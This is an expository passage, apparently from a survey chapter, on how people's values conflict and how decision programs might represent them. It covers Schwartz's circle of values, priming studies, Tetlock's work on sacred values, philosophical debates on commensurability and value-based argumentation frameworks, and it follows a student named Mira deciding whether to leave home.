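| Participants | Time between measurements | Stress, free map | Stress, Schwartz's groups imposed |
|---|---|---|---|
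| 811 pupils in Germany and neighbouring countries | 9 months | 0.068 | 0.074 |
| 129 students in Britain | 1 year | 0.17 | 0.19 |
| 119 students in Britain | 3 months | 0.15 | 0.23 |

The pupils' changes followed the circle closely, apart from two swaps between neighbouring values. In the three-month study, stimulation was near tradition and conformity, which should be on the opposite side of the circle, and students who came to value stimulation more tended to value hedonism less. Bardi and colleagues had considered that a value system might need time to settle after a change. The poorer fit at three months is compatible with that, but also with the noise expected in a sample of 119 people.

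Each person's scores were centred, so a rise in one value forces a fall in others, as in the Cardiff rankings, but not necessarily in the opposing value. A more serious limitation is that each person contributed only one change. The maps show that people whose self-direction rose more tended to show a larger fall in tradition, but they don't track anyone through the repeated conflicts that are supposed to cause this.

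### Priming one value and observing its opposite

Maio and his co-authors also tested whether priming a value, which means bringing it to mind without trying to change its importance, affects what people do. In one experiment, students unscrambled sentences containing words for either security or self-direction and then worked with a leaky pen and sticky crayons. The researchers scored cleanliness from 1 to 4 by how soon a student took a cleaning wipe or asked for another pen. In another experiment, they measured curiosity as the share of quiz questions a student couldn't answer and wanted to know more about.

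In the last experiment, students memorised and sorted words that primed achievement or benevolence. They then had five minutes to find words in a grid, after which the researcher asked how long they would be willing to help with future research without pay. The table gives standardised scores for both measures, with 0 as the average.

| Behaviour | Participants | Matching value primed | Neither value primed | Opposed value primed |
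|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cleanliness (security) | 58 | 3.21 | 2.84 | 2.30 |
| Curiosity (self-direction) | 60 | 0.46 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| Words found (achievement) | 107 | 0.71 | −0.17 | −0.54 |
| Time volunteered (benevolence) | 107 | 0.85 | −0.13 | −0.73 |

Every row is in the predicted order, but for cleanliness and curiosity only the difference between the two primed groups was reliable. Neither group differed reliably from the unprimed students, so these experiments don't show that priming one value suppressed the behaviour tied to its opposite. The researchers argue that one-sided tests would make the suppression significant. In a further experiment, students primed with tradition were less inclined to deny having faults, and those primed with stimulation were more inclined to, as expected. Neither prime had the expected effect on how much students claimed good qualities.

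The experiment on achievement and benevolence gives better evidence. Students primed with achievement volunteered clearly less time than unprimed students, and those primed with benevolence found somewhat fewer words in a grid (p = 0.07). The two activities didn't compete, because finding words doesn't use up the time or energy needed to volunteer later. If the result holds, thinking about success made people less willing to help even though helping wouldn't have made them less successful, which is close to what Schwartz means by motivational opposition.

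There are reasons to be cautious about this finding. None of the experiments primed an unrelated value, so perhaps thinking about any other value would have reduced volunteering. All the participants were British undergraduates. Priming studies, which test whether a few words change someone's behaviour minutes later, also have a poor record of replication. Even if the effect is real, it concerns how motivated people were and doesn't imply that they had to choose between success and helping.

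### Values during everyday acts

Schwartz's own claim is about single acts. *Behavioral Signatures of Values in Everyday Behavior in Retrospective and Real-Time Self-Reports* (Skimina, Cieciuch and colleagues, 2019), which he co-wrote, puts it in terms of traits and states: a person can hold two opposed values as traits but can't promote both in the same act.

To study acts as they happened, the researchers contacted participants seven times a day for a week. Each time, participants described what they had done in the past 15 minutes and rated how important nine values had been to them while doing it. The analysis covered 9,416 acts by 374 people and found meaningful links between values and ordinary activities. A related paper, *Testing the circular structure and importance hierarchy of value states*, covers 13,873 acts by 374 people. It claims to be the first direct assessment of whether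 the circle comes from conflicts experienced in real-time behaviour, which implies that the evidence from surveys, response times and priming had all been indirect.

This method brings researchers much closer to decisions, and it can separate Ana's good days from her bad ones. It also raises a difficulty for any program that attaches fixed value labels to actions. Skimina and her co-authors cite earlier work on "value-ambivalent" behaviour, which some people do because of values on one side of the circle and others because of values on the opposite side. For example, one recruit may join the army for adventure, and another because every man in his family has served. Across many recruits, the two motives may cancel out, so joining the army seems unrelated to either value.

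The ratings also measure how important a value was to someone during an act, while most programs need a measure of whether the act served that value. For example, a man may quarrel with his children about a wedding custom because tradition matters so much to him, and permanently put them off the custom.

### Defining conflict by what actions do

A definition based on the effects of actions avoids having to infer conflict from anyone's ratings. Chhogyal, Nayak and colleagues (2019), in *On Conforming and Conflicting Values*, give each value *v* a level, a number that goes up when an action promotes the value and down when an action demotes it. (They call this number a "value state", but it isn't the psychologists' value state.) For an action *a* carried out in a situation *s*, the level can rise, fall or stay the same:

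(s, a, v) → v↑, v↓ or v↔

Two values conflict with respect to *a* and *s* if one rises and the other falls, and conform if both rise or both fall. For example, a buyer who values frugality and quality chooses a flimsy table for $100 over a sturdy one for $200. Frugality rises and quality falls, so the values conflict. If the shop then offers the sturdy table at half price, buying it raises both, so the same two values conform.

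Chhogyal and his co-authors classify the effects of a single action, whereas value conflict as defined so far comes from comparing several actions. Mira's case shows the difference. Suppose also that her present life serves self-direction and tradition at 0.4 each. Leaving changes these levels to 0.9 and 0.1, and staying changes them to 0.1 and 0.9, so the two values conflict with respect to leaving and with respect to staying. Deferring raises both levels to 0.5, so the values conform with respect to deferring. Mira still has a value conflict in the earlier sense, because leaving would give her much more self-direction than deferring, and staying would give her much more tradition.

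They also define a stronger relation that doesn't depend on a particular action. Two values are inherently conflicting if every action, in every situation where it is possible, either promotes one and demotes the other or leaves both unchanged. Their example is a free market economy and a regulated economy. A legislator who supports a higher tariff demotes the first and promotes the second, and they claim that any action promoting one will demote the other. Even this pair is doubtful, because if private companies secretly agree to fix prices, the market becomes less free without becoming more regulated.

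Under the definition of inherent conflict, opposite positions on Schwartz's circle cannot all be inherent conflicts. Suppose that self-direction and stimulation both inherently conflicted with tradition. Any action that raised tradition would lower both, any action that lowered tradition would raise both, and any action that did not affect tradition would affect neither. Self-direction and stimulation would therefore always rise and fall together. Chhogyal and colleagues prove this in general and conclude that values that always rise and fall together should count as one value, so no value can have more than one inherent opposite. But someone who decides for herself to keep a quiet, predictable job serves self-direction without serving stimulation, so the two are different values and at most one of them could be the inherent opposite of tradition.

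Two values inherently conflict only if every action changes both or neither. A woman who keeps every religious holiday with her parents and spends her summers climbing abroad shows that stimulation and tradition don't meet this definition. Going to a holiday meal raises tradition without changing stimulation, and climbing in a new country raises stimulation without changing tradition, as long as she misses no holiday. Either act is enough to rule out an inherent conflict. Chhogyal et al. give an abstract example of two values that move in opposite directions whenever both change, but don't inherently conflict because one action changes only one of them.

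They call a set of values inconsistent if it contains an inherently conflicting pair. If a designer entered stimulation and tradition as such a pair, the program would classify the climber's values as inconsistent, although she lives by both without difficulty.

Whether a conflict counts as inherent also depends on which actions the program includes. If Mira's program includes only leaving and staying, self-direction and tradition conflict in every available action, so they conflict inherently. Adding the option to defer removes the inherent conflict, although the two values have not changed.

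Schwartz's claim about single acts is weaker than a claim of inherent conflict. It rules out acts that promote both values but allows acts that promote one and don't affect the other, so the climber is not a counterexample. A musician who composes a new setting of an old hymn for her congregation might be one, since she seems to serve both self-direction and tradition. Schwartz usually makes the more cautious claim that pursuing one value is *likely* to get in the way of its opposite. On that reading, acts that promote tradition promote self-direction less often than they would if the two values were unrelated. A program could use this as a first guess about an unfamiliar option, but should drop the guess once it has information about how the option affects each value.

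## How value conflicts enter moral decisions

Two values can conflict in a choice that is not a moral problem. Someone with no dependants who chooses between a safe job and an exciting one trades security against stimulation, but she wrongs nobody either way. A government deciding whether to read private messages to catch terrorists faces a moral problem, because it has duties both to protect people and to respect their freedom. An official who could take a bribe faces a third kind of conflict. Refusing serves benevolence, because it protects the people who rely on him. Accepting serves power, but his wish for wealth gives him no moral reason to accept.

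Schwartz's circle includes all three kinds of conflict but doesn't distinguish between them. The axis that opposes concern for others to one's own success separates morality from self-interest reasonably well in the official's case, but not in the others. The job-seeker's and the government's conflicts both lie on the other axis, and the doctor choosing between her sick brother and a refugee clinic faces a moral conflict between values that are next to each other on the circle.

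This matters once a program weighs considerations against each other. If it gives weight to the official's interest in power and adds that to the other considerations, a large enough bribe will be justified. Excluding self-interest altogether would be too strict, since few people think someone must turn down a promotion to spare a colleague mild disappointment. The designer has to decide when self-interest may count against a moral reason, and how much.

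Researchers also use Moral Foundations Theory, which starts from moral concerns, to find values in text. Its usual version lists care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity, and pairs each with a vice, such as care with harm. Van der Meer, Jonker and colleagues (2023) point out in *Do Differences in Values Influence Disagreements in Online Discussions?* that the theory does not define how these foundations relate to each other. Care and authority can still conflict in a particular choice, such as when a hospital orders a nurse to send a patient home too early.

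Van der Meer and colleagues used Schwartz's theory to compare the values of Reddit users because it has more values and a structure. In most of their 100 tests, the evidence favoured the view that users who disagreed had value profiles as similar as those of users who agreed. However, software estimated the profiles from users' comments, so poor estimates may have hidden a real link between values and disagreement.

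### Cooperation, voting and contact with outsiders

Schwartz (1996), in *Value Priorities and Behavior*, suggests that values may have little influence on behaviour when they don't conflict, because habit is enough in those cases. When they do conflict, he expects behaviour to depend on the trade-off between them, and he supports this with three studies from Israel.

In one study, 90 students rated the importance of 56 values and then divided money between themselves and an anonymous partner. They could take 2.5 shekels and give 2, take 3 and give 1, or take 2.5 and give nothing. The first option counted as cooperation because it gave the partner the most and left the student with half a shekel less than the most profitable option. As Schwartz had predicted, benevolence had the strongest positive association with cooperation and power had the strongest negative one. The six values he expected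 to matter accounted for 28% of the variance in whether students cooperated.

In another, 151 Jewish teachers rated their willingness to have seven kinds of contact with Israeli Arabs, from occasional superficial contact to having their children play together. Universalism favoured contact most strongly, and tradition counted most strongly against it. In both studies, Schwartz then divided participants at the median on each of the two main values:

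| | Both values low | Only the favourable value high | Only the unfavourable value high | Both values high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students who cooperated (benevolence for, power against) | 43% | 87% | 35% | 43% |
| Teachers' willingness, 1 to 5 (universalism for, tradition against) | 3.01 | 3.98 | 2.31 | 2.94 |

Benevolence made a large difference to cooperation only among students who gave power low importance. Among the teachers, the effects of benevolence and power added up, and those who rated both highly were about as willing to cooperate as those who rated neither highly. A program that adds up separate weights could reproduce the teachers' pattern more easily than the students'. The students' pattern is less certain, however, because only 14 students rated both values highly and only 14 rated neither highly.

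Universalism and tradition are not opposite each other on the circle, and the four groups of teachers were of similar size, so a teacher's rating of one value barely predicted her rating of the other. The two values conflicted because contact with Arabs involved both tolerance and the protection of one's own customs. In a parallel study, Muslim Arabs who valued achievement more were more open to contact with Jews. Schwartz attributes this to the lack of a separate Arab economy or university in Israel, which meant that Arabs who wanted professional success had to seek it among Jews. The order of values on the circle did not predict this result, and he concludes that researchers have to analyse what an act means in its setting.

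In the voting study, 769 Jewish voters in a national survey rated 37 values and named the party they had voted for in 1988. The researchers calculated the weighted combination of values that best separated the voters of eight parties. This combination put the parties in almost the same order as experts' ratings of how liberal each party was (rank correlation 0.95). Voters for the religious parties gave tradition an average rating of 5.49, compared with 2.45 among voters for Mapam-Ratz, the most liberal group.

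Using values alone, the researchers assigned 51% of voters to the right party. Guessing that everyone had voted for Likud would have been right for about 40%. The tradition score also includes the importance of being devout, which partly guarantees its link with religious parties. Since the survey took place two years after the election, supporting a party may have changed some people's values.

A single group of values predicts rather little. In *One and the same?*, Scharfbillig, Cieciuch and Davidov (2024) compared the four groups with economic preferences, such as altruism, trust and willingness to take risks, among 339 people in Poland and Germany. The strongest correlation was 0.32, between self-transcendence and altruism. They add that experiments with money always appeal to self-enhancement, because wealth belongs to that group. Such experiments, including the students' game, therefore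 reveal more about conflicts between oneself and others than about those between openness and conservation.

### Reasoning when two values matter about equally

These studies concern what people choose, while the psychologist Philip Tetlock was interested in how they reason beforehand. His value pluralism model, set out in 1986 in *A value pluralism model of ideological reasoning*, predicts that people reason in more complex ways when an issue brings into conflict two values that are important to them, and about equally important. A person can play down a value that clearly matters less to her, but she has more reason to look for distinctions and compromises when the two are close in importance.

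Researchers use integrative complexity to score how far someone recognises several sides of an issue and connects them. Tetlock (1984) scored confidential interviews with 89 members of the British House of Commons. Moderate socialists showed the most complex reasoning, followed by moderate conservatives, with extreme socialists and extreme conservatives last. An early version of Tetlock's value pluralism model could explain this if moderate socialists cared strongly about both freedom and equality. But politicians at the extremes might simplify for other reasons, such as seldom having to defend a compromise.

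Koo and Min (2001), in *Integrative Complexity of Reasoning*, tested more directly whether value conflict makes reasoning more complex by using people's own rankings of the conflicting values. The complexity of their reasoning depended on how close the two values were in rank, how high they ranked on average, and the interaction between these factors. Whether people were liberal or conservative explained little beyond this conflict. In a second study, people reasoned in more complex ways when their role made them more accountable, so value conflict is not the only cause.

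The model did worse outside politics. *Everyday value conflicts and integrative complexity of thought* (2002) examined how 126 students of social science, business and technology reasoned about everyday conflicts, and the results did not support the model. Mira's priorities of 0.8 and 0.7 are high and close together, so the model predicts complex reasoning, but her choice is a personal one, where the evidence is weaker. Complex reasoning also isn't necessarily better, because someone can find a subtle compromise when they should have simply refused one of the two claims.

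### Putting a price on a sacred value

People sometimes refuse to weigh one value against another. Tetlock, Kristel and colleagues (2000), in *The Psychology of the Unthinkable*, define a sacred value as one that a moral community treats as infinitely important, which rules out trading it for ordinary goods. They call such an exchange a taboo trade-off, and a choice between sacred values a tragic trade-off.

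For their first experiment, they recruited 127 students from campus political groups and identified 90 as clear libertarians, conservatives, liberals or socialists. The students judged five ordinary purchases, such as food and legal advice, and nine trades that American law prohibited, including the sale of votes, organs and adoption rights. Average outrage, on an index built from seven-point ratings, was 4.48 for the forbidden trades and 2.68 for the ordinary ones. Libertarians hardly reacted to the forbidden trades, which suggests that what counts as sacred depends on the community.

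Liberal and conservative students also said they were more willing to campaign against a market in adoption rights if they were asked after reading the list of trades (5.68 and 5.46 out of 7) than if they were asked before (4.35 and 4.48). Tetlock and colleagues call this moral cleansing, in which people who feel tainted by a forbidden thought reaffirm the value it threatened. They acknowledge that the list may instead have made the threat of such markets seem more serious.

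In the second experiment, 228 people read about a hospital director who could save Johnny, a five-year-old who needed a liver transplant. In the taboo version, the operation would cost $1,000,000 that the hospital could otherwise spend on equipment and salaries. In the tragic version, there was only one liver, and another boy needed it just as badly. The stories also differed in what the director chose and whether he found the decision easy. The table shows average outrage at the director on a scale from 1 to 7.

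| | Taboo trade-off | Tragic trade-off |
|---|---|---|
| He saves Johnny | 2.45 | 3.72 |
| He chooses the alternative | 5.41 | 3.81 |
| He decides quickly and easily | 3.23 | 4.37 |
| He decides slowly and with difficulty | 4.48 | 3.18 |

Participants thought worse of the hospital director when he deliberated for a long time over a choice between a life and money, but better of him when he did so over a choice between two lives. Fiske and Tetlock offer an explanation in *Taboo Trade-offs*. They observe that people asked to put a price on their children or an act of friendship find the question offensive as well as difficult. On this view, part of being a good parent or friend is refusing to make such comparisons, so making one already damages the relationship. Philosophers call this constitutive incommensurability. A simpler explanation is that participants took the director's hesitation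 over the money as a sign of bad character.

The tragic version has the same value, a child's life, on both sides, so Schwartz's circle shows no opposition there. Yet people think this kind of moral choice deserves long and serious thought.

People's refusals are also less firm than they sound. Tetlock (2003), in *Thinking the unthinkable*, reports that people often accept a taboo trade-off once someone presents it as routine or tragic. For example, the hospital director could say that the million dollars would save other patients. A program that gave life infinite weight would therefore match what people say better than what they accept. A program that displayed a price for Johnny's life might offend people even if it recommended saving him.

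### Whether values share a common scale

Two values may be comparable even if people refuse to compare them. Philosophers have argued separately about whether values can be incomparable, and their answers affect whether adding up weighted values can be right even in principle.

John Stuart Mill defends a single scale in *Utilitarianism* (1861). Moral rules sometimes conflict, and he thinks people need either one fundamental principle or a fixed order of precedence among several to settle these conflicts. If each rule has independent authority, he argues, there is no "common umpire", and people will decide according to their own wishes. Mill chooses utility, meaning happiness, as the umpire because he holds that happiness is the only thing desirable as an end and that the other rules get their authority from it.

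Needing a common scale to settle conflicts between values doesn't prove that one exists. W. D. Ross develops this objection in *The Right and the Good* (1930). Suppose that keeping a promise to one person would produce 1,000 units of good, while breaking it would produce 1,001 units for someone else, with all other consequences equal. Mill's principle, applied directly, favours breaking the promise. Ross thinks that we plainly have no duty to break it, so the promise must matter in its own right. A defender of a common scale can answer by giving the kept promise a value of its own, say 50 units. This preserves the scale but gives up Mill's claim that only happiness counts, and the defender must now justify the number 50.

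According to Ross, we have several basic duties, among them keeping promises, repairing wrongs, showing gratitude, helping others and not harming them. He calls them *prima facie* duties because we ought to fulfil each one unless a more pressing duty outweighs it. Someone who has promised to meet a friend for a trivial purpose should break that promise if doing so lets them help the victims of an accident. Ross thinks we can't work this out from a general ranking of duties. We have to judge the whole situation, and our judgement may be wrong. Mill's worry applies here too, because two careful people can weigh the same duties differently, and Ross has no further procedure to offer them. He would reply that moral life is that complicated. A programmer who follows Ross can list the duties but will need another way to weigh them, probably by using people's judgements about cases.

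Isaiah Berlin's argument in *Two Concepts of Liberty* (1958) concerns whole ways of life and political ideals. He holds that people pursue many genuinely valuable ultimate ends, some of which cannot be fully achieved together, even in a perfect society. For example, complete liberty for the strong is incompatible with equality for the weak. If he is right, some loss is unavoidable, and a politician who promises to reconcile every value is mistaken.

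Berlin's premises don't by themselves rule out a common scale. A family that can afford either a larger house or a year abroad, but not both, may still know which is better. To reach incommensurability, Berlin also needs the premise that conflicting values have no common measure, which doesn't follow from the fact that we can't have everything. His favourite example, liberty against equality, is also a problem for the circle. Schwartz's survey counts freedom under self-direction and equality under universalism, which are adjacent on the circle. A program that estimated conflict from these positions would therefore predict little between liberty and equality, though political philosophers have argued about the two for centuries.

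In *Ethical Consistency* (1965), Bernard Williams argues that a person can act for the best and still reasonably regret what she did not do, as Agamemnon might after sacrificing his daughter so that his fleet could sail. Williams takes this regret to show that the obligation she did not meet still has force, even though another overrode it. He contrasts this with a conflict between beliefs, where someone who gives up one of two contradictory beliefs as false has no reason to miss it.

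R. M. Hare's *Moral Thinking* (1981) gives a good reply to the claim that regret shows an overridden obligation has survived. We bring children up to feel bad about breaking promises because people with that feeling usually act better, and they still feel bad when breaking a promise is right. Their regret would then be evidence of a sound upbringing, and the obligation need not have survived. People can also regret a loss when all values are measured on a single scale, particularly if one person loses and another gains. Still, Williams and Ross draw attention to what someone may owe after rightly breaking a promise. If Mira promised her parents to take over the shop and then rightly leaves, she may owe them an explanation or some help finding a successor. A program that outputs only the best option keeps no record of these obligations.

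Ruth Chang, in *The Possibility of Parity* (2002), questions the assumption that when two options are comparable, either one is better or they are equal. Suppose that Mira, after careful thought, judges neither leaving nor staying to be better. The university then offers her a free bus pass if she leaves. Leaving with the pass is better than leaving without it, but she still doesn't judge it better than staying. If leaving and staying had been exactly equal, even a small improvement should have made leaving better, so they were not equal.

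When neither of two options is better and they are not equal, many philosophers would conclude that they are incomparable. Chang disagrees, using a comparison of creativity between Mozart and Michelangelo. A very bad sculptor is clearly less creative than Mozart, and so comparable with him. A series of tiny improvements could make this sculptor as creative as Michelangelo. Chang's key premise is that no single such improvement can make two comparable things incomparable. If so, Michelangelo is comparable with Mozart too, though neither is more creative and they are not equally creative. She calls this fourth relation parity.

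The strongest alternative comes from John Broome, who suggests that such cases are vague. One option may be better, but "better" has no sharp boundary, just as no exact number of hairs separates bald people from the rest. That would also explain why the chain of small steps seems to have no break. Chang replies that we can settle a borderline case of baldness by stipulation and lose nothing, but settling Mira's choice that way would seem to leave a real question unanswered. Her reply rests on a feeling that Broome's supporters may not share. If either of them is right, a program's result may be more precise than the values allow when it picks a winner by 0.01. Formal methods can also leave two options unranked.

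### From the priorities people have to those they ought to have

The psychological studies above all describe people's priorities, but none shows that anyone ought to have them. David Hume noticed in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40) that writers pass from claims about what is the case to claims about what ought to be without explaining how the second follows from the first. Voters for the religious parties cared far more about tradition than voters for Mapam-Ratz did, but the two averages can't show which voters were right. Taking the mean of the two groups wouldn't help, since it would change if one group had more children.

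Moral Foundations Theory leaves the same gap. It records which concerns people treat as moral, and people have treated slavery as morally acceptable.

A survey of people's values can't justify a recommendation without a premise about whose priorities count, and why. Suppose most citizens rank security above freedom. It doesn't follow that the government ought to read private messages unless we add a premise, such as that governments ought to follow the majority's priorities. That premise is plausible for a parks budget, but much less plausible if the government reads only the messages of a minority, whose members may have rights that a majority can't vote away.

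For Mira, a better premise would be that people ought to act on their own considered priorities in decisions that mainly concern their own lives. Together with the facts about her options, this premise might justify leaving. But if she has promised to take over the shop, the decision no longer mainly concerns her own life. The word "considered" also matters, because she might answer a questionnaire differently after a long talk with her father.

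Some philosophers think that what is right depends entirely on what people value. They still have to say whether they mean the agent's values, everyone's values, or the values people would have if they were well informed, because the right act can depend on which they choose. Collecting more survey data wouldn't settle this. A designer who uses average ratings as a program's weights has chosen one of these answers and needs a moral argument for it.

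## Ranking values: arguments that depend on the audience

A program doesn't need numerical weights if it only ranks values by importance. Somebody still has to supply and justify the ranking, but this is easier than supplying and justifying weights. Mira can say that self-direction comes before tradition without deciding by how much. Value-based argumentation uses this kind of ranking. The program stores arguments for and against each option, along with the value that each argument promotes. Two audiences that rank the values differently can draw different conclusions from the same arguments.

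### Arguments and attacks

Dung (1995), in *On the acceptability of arguments and its fundamental role in nonmonotonic reasoning*, set out the theory that this method extends. His argumentation framework has two parts: a set of arguments and a list of which arguments attack which. It ignores the content of the arguments. Three definitions determine which arguments someone can accept together:

- A set of arguments is conflict-free if no member attacks another member.
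- A conflict-free set is admissible if it can defend itself, so that whenever any argument attacks a member, some member attacks that argument in return.
- A preferred extension is an admissible set that is as large as possible, meaning that no larger admissible set contains it.

One of Dung's examples concerns Richard Nixon. He was a Republican, which suggests that he was not a pacifist, and a Quaker, which suggests that he was. The two arguments attack each other, so there are two preferred extensions, each containing one argument. A cautious reasoner accepts neither argument, while a bolder one may accept either, but the framework gives no reason to prefer one.

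In *Value-Based Argumentation Frameworks*, Bench-Capon looks to the values behind arguments to explain why people disagree. Suppose one person wants to raise income tax to promote equality, and another opposes the increase because enterprise deserves a reward. Each can admit that the other has a point and still keep their own conclusion, because they rank equality and enterprise differently.

Bench-Capon therefore adds a set of values to Dung's framework, a function *val* that gives each argument one value, and an audience's preferences among the values. An attack succeeds unless the audience prefers the value of the argument under attack:

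X defeats Y if X attacks Y and the audience does not rank val(Y) above val(X).

An attack succeeds if the two arguments have the same value or if the audience hasn't ranked their values. The program deletes the attacks that fail and applies Dung's definitions to the rest.

Nobody should be able to dismiss a fact by preferring another value, so in *Value-based Argumentation* Atkinson and Bench-Capon give factual arguments the value "truth" and require every audience to rank it first.

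Bench-Capon calls an argument objectively acceptable if every ranking leads to its acceptance, subjectively acceptable if only some rankings do, and indefensible if none does. A complete ranking usually settles which arguments are accepted. It yields exactly one preferred extension, which is never empty, as long as no circle of attacks consists entirely of arguments for the same value. If the arguments in a circle promote at least two values, an argument for a lower-ranked value must attack one for a higher-ranked value at some point. That attack fails, which breaks the circle.

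### Mira's arguments

Mira's choice can be written as four arguments:

| Argument | Value | Attacks |
|---|---|---|
| A: Mira should leave to study abroad | Self-direction | B |
| B: Mira should stay and run the shop | Tradition | A |
| C: Her parents cannot manage alone | Benevolence | A |
| D: A cousin has agreed to run the shop | Truth | C |

No argument attacks D, so every audience accepts it. Every audience also ranks truth above benevolence, so D defeats C and every audience rejects C. Audiences differ only on A and B. Those that rank self-direction above tradition accept A, and those with the reverse ranking accept B. Mira ranks self-direction higher, so she accepts A, the argument for leaving.

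The cousin's offer matters to only some audiences. The three values other than truth can be ranked in six ways, and the next table shows what each audience accepts with and without D.

| Ranking, highest first | Accepted with D | Accepted without D |
|---|---|---|
| Self-direction, tradition, benevolence | A, D | A, C |
| Self-direction, benevolence, tradition | A, D | A, C |
| Benevolence, self-direction, tradition | A, D | B, C |
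| Any of the three with tradition above self-direction | B, D | B, C |

D changes the decision only for an audience that ranks benevolence first and tradition last. Without the cousin, this audience wants Mira to stay for her parents' sake.

In the first two rows without D, the audience accepts both A and C. It thinks that Mira should leave and also that her parents can't manage alone, because C's attack on A fails but nothing refutes C. The program therefore keeps a record of what Mira may owe her parents after rightly leaving, as Bernard Williams would want. But this record depends on how someone drew the attacks. A and B attack each other, so whichever wins removes the other from the accepted set, and the claim of tradition disappears when Mira leaves.

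If Mira can't rank self-direction and tradition, both attacks between A and B succeed, which produces two preferred extensions, one with A and D and one with B and D. This is a reasonable result for someone who finds neither option better, but it is the same whether she considers the two values equal, incomparable or, in Ruth Chang's term, on a par.

### Persuading an audience, and adding arguments

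Suppose that Mira's father ranks tradition first and she wants to convince him. Atkinson and Bench-Capon point out that in persuasion the listener's ranking counts, because people accept an argument only if it succeeds on their own ranking. Mira could try to change her father's priorities, but priorities tend to be stable. It would be easier to add the argument that the cousin will keep up the shop's customs, so tradition doesn't require Mira to stay. This argument appeals to tradition, the same value as B, so its attack on B succeeds for every audience. Everyone, including her father, then accepts A without changing their ranking.

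Bench-Capon's main example shows that an argument every audience accepts can lose that status in the same way. Hal, a diabetic, loses his insulin through no fault of his own and takes some from the house of Carla, another diabetic, while she is out. Bench-Capon writes the dispute as six arguments, each promoting either life or property, and finds that every audience accepts that Hal must compensate Carla or replace the insulin.

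For an audience that puts property first, this is simple. The only attack on Hal's duty to compensate is the plea that nobody should die through poverty, which promotes life and so fails. If life comes first, the reasoning has more steps:

1. Hal claims that a person may use other people's property to save his own life. The argument that he is endangering Carla's life defeats this claim.
2. With Hal's claim gone, nothing defeats the principle that nobody may save his own life by endangering someone else's.
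3. That principle defeats the plea of poverty, so Hal's duty to compensate Carla stands.

Now suppose Carla is a pharmacist and doesn't need the insulin herself. The argument about her life no longer applies, and an audience that puts life first concludes that Hal may take the insulin without paying. "Objectively acceptable" therefore means acceptable on every ranking *given these arguments*. If somebody leaves out an argument or adds a bad one, every audience may agree on the wrong answer.

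Atkinson and Bench-Capon also apply the method to courts. In Young v Hitchens (1844), a fisherman had almost closed his net when a competitor went through the gap and caught the fish. The court found for the competitor, partly because it thought judges shouldn't regulate competition. A later court could accept the same arguments but decide for the fisherman by ranking economic activity above the limits on its own role.

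### Generating objections from changes of state

Somebody had to write Mira's four arguments and choose a value for each. Atkinson and Bench-Capon automate part of this work with a transition system, a model of the possible situations and the actions that lead from one to another. Each situation, or state, is a list of the facts that hold in it. A transition depends on what everyone involved does at the same time, so the same action by Mira can lead to different states. A function δ labels the change from state *q* to state *q′* for each value *v*:

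δ(q, q′, v) = + (promoted), – (demoted) or = (not affected)

Suppose, as before, that Mira's present life serves self-direction and tradition at 0.4 each. Comparing each option's scores with 0.4 gives these labels:

| | Self-direction | Tradition |
|---|---|---|
| Leave | + | – |
| Stay | – | + |
| Defer for a year | + | + |

Every plus sign can produce an argument of a standard form: in the present circumstances, Mira should do this action to reach that state, which achieves a goal and promotes this value. The program then works through 17 critical questions, each of which describes a way to object. Some concern facts, such as whether the present circumstances are as she believes. Others depend on the labels:

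- Does the action demote another value? Leaving has a minus sign for tradition, so the program generates an objection to leaving.
- Is there another way to promote the same value? Deferring also has a plus sign for self-direction, which generates a second objection.
- Does the action rule out another action that would promote a different value? Leaving rules out staying, which promotes tradition.

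Another critical question is whether other people's actions might change the plan's outcome. In *Action-Based Alternating Transition Systems for Arguments about Action*, Atkinson and Bench-Capon extended their account of practical reasoning to cases where the effect of an action depends partly on someone else's choice. Argument D is weak on this point. The cousin has agreed to run the shop, but Mira's parents need him to turn up, and it is only a prediction that he will. In a transition system, Mira's leaving would have two possible results, depending on whether the cousin turns up, and it would demote benevolence only if he didn't.

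Atkinson and Bench-Capon work through a larger example about reducing deaths on British roads. The government can install speed cameras, which intrude on privacy, or educate motorists, which costs money. They assume that cameras would slow motorists down and that slower driving would save lives. If the government ranks its budget above life and life above freedom, it installs cameras. If it ranks the budget first and freedom above life, it does nothing, since cameras are too intrusive and education too expensive. If it can afford to put life above both, cameras and education are equally acceptable, and Atkinson and Bench-Capon would choose education because it saves lives without reducing anyone's privacy.

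An audience can still have a bad ranking. The official who is offered a bribe could put power first, and the argument for taking the money would win. One of the critical questions is whether the value in an argument is legitimate. A designer could use it to exclude the official's wish for wealth, but the designer has to decide whether that wish is legitimate. Atkinson and Bench-Capon's *Addressing Moral Problems Through Practical Reasoning* uses transition systems to separate what someone ought to do prudentially from what they ought to do morally.

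### The cost of checking every ranking

Once a program has one audience's complete ranking, it can find the accepted arguments quickly, provided that no circle of attacks involves only one value. It is much harder to find out whether at least one audience would accept an argument, or whether every audience would. *Algorithms and Complexity Results for Persuasive Argumentation* (2011) shows a separate graph of the surviving attacks for each of the six rankings of three values. Schwartz's ten values have 3,628,800 rankings, and the nineteen values of the later theory have about 1.2 × 10¹⁷.

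Deciding whether an argument is acceptable to some audience doesn't require trying every ranking of values, but Atkinson and Bench-Capon report that the problem is NP-complete. A program can quickly check a proposed ranking, but no known method always finds a suitable one quickly, and most computer scientists doubt that such a method exists. Deciding whether an argument is acceptable to all audiences is coNP-complete. One ranking that rejects the argument is enough to show that it isn't acceptable to all of them, but finding that ranking may take a very long time. Researchers have found fast methods for some classes of framework.

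Morgan and Wyner think this difficulty seriously limits the method's use in realistic situations. The difficulty is smaller for a program that advises only Mira, because the program needs only her ranking. It matters for a public consultation, where the organisers may want to know whether a proposal could persuade people with different priorities. Even then, the organisers could ask the participants for their rankings and check only those.

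Schwartz's circle could also be used to reduce the number of rankings. If it is right, few people would probably rank two opposed values, such as self-direction and tradition, far above the rest. Atkinson and Bench-Capon allow a designer to restrict which rankings count as possible audiences, so a designer could leave out rankings with both of these values at the top. That would save time but might exclude Mira's ranking.

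A family or a committee may also need a single answer from several rankings. Morgan and Wyner describe two approaches: combining the rankings before evaluating the arguments, or evaluating the arguments for each person and then combining the resulting graphs. Combining rankings by majority vote can fail. Suppose Mira ranks self-direction first, then tradition, then benevolence. Her father ranks tradition first, then benevolence, then self-direction, and her mother ranks benevolence first, then self-direction, then tradition. Majorities then prefer self-direction to tradition, tradition to benevolence, and benevolence to self-direction. These preferences form a cycle, so they don't produce a ranking for the family.

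### How researchers represent values

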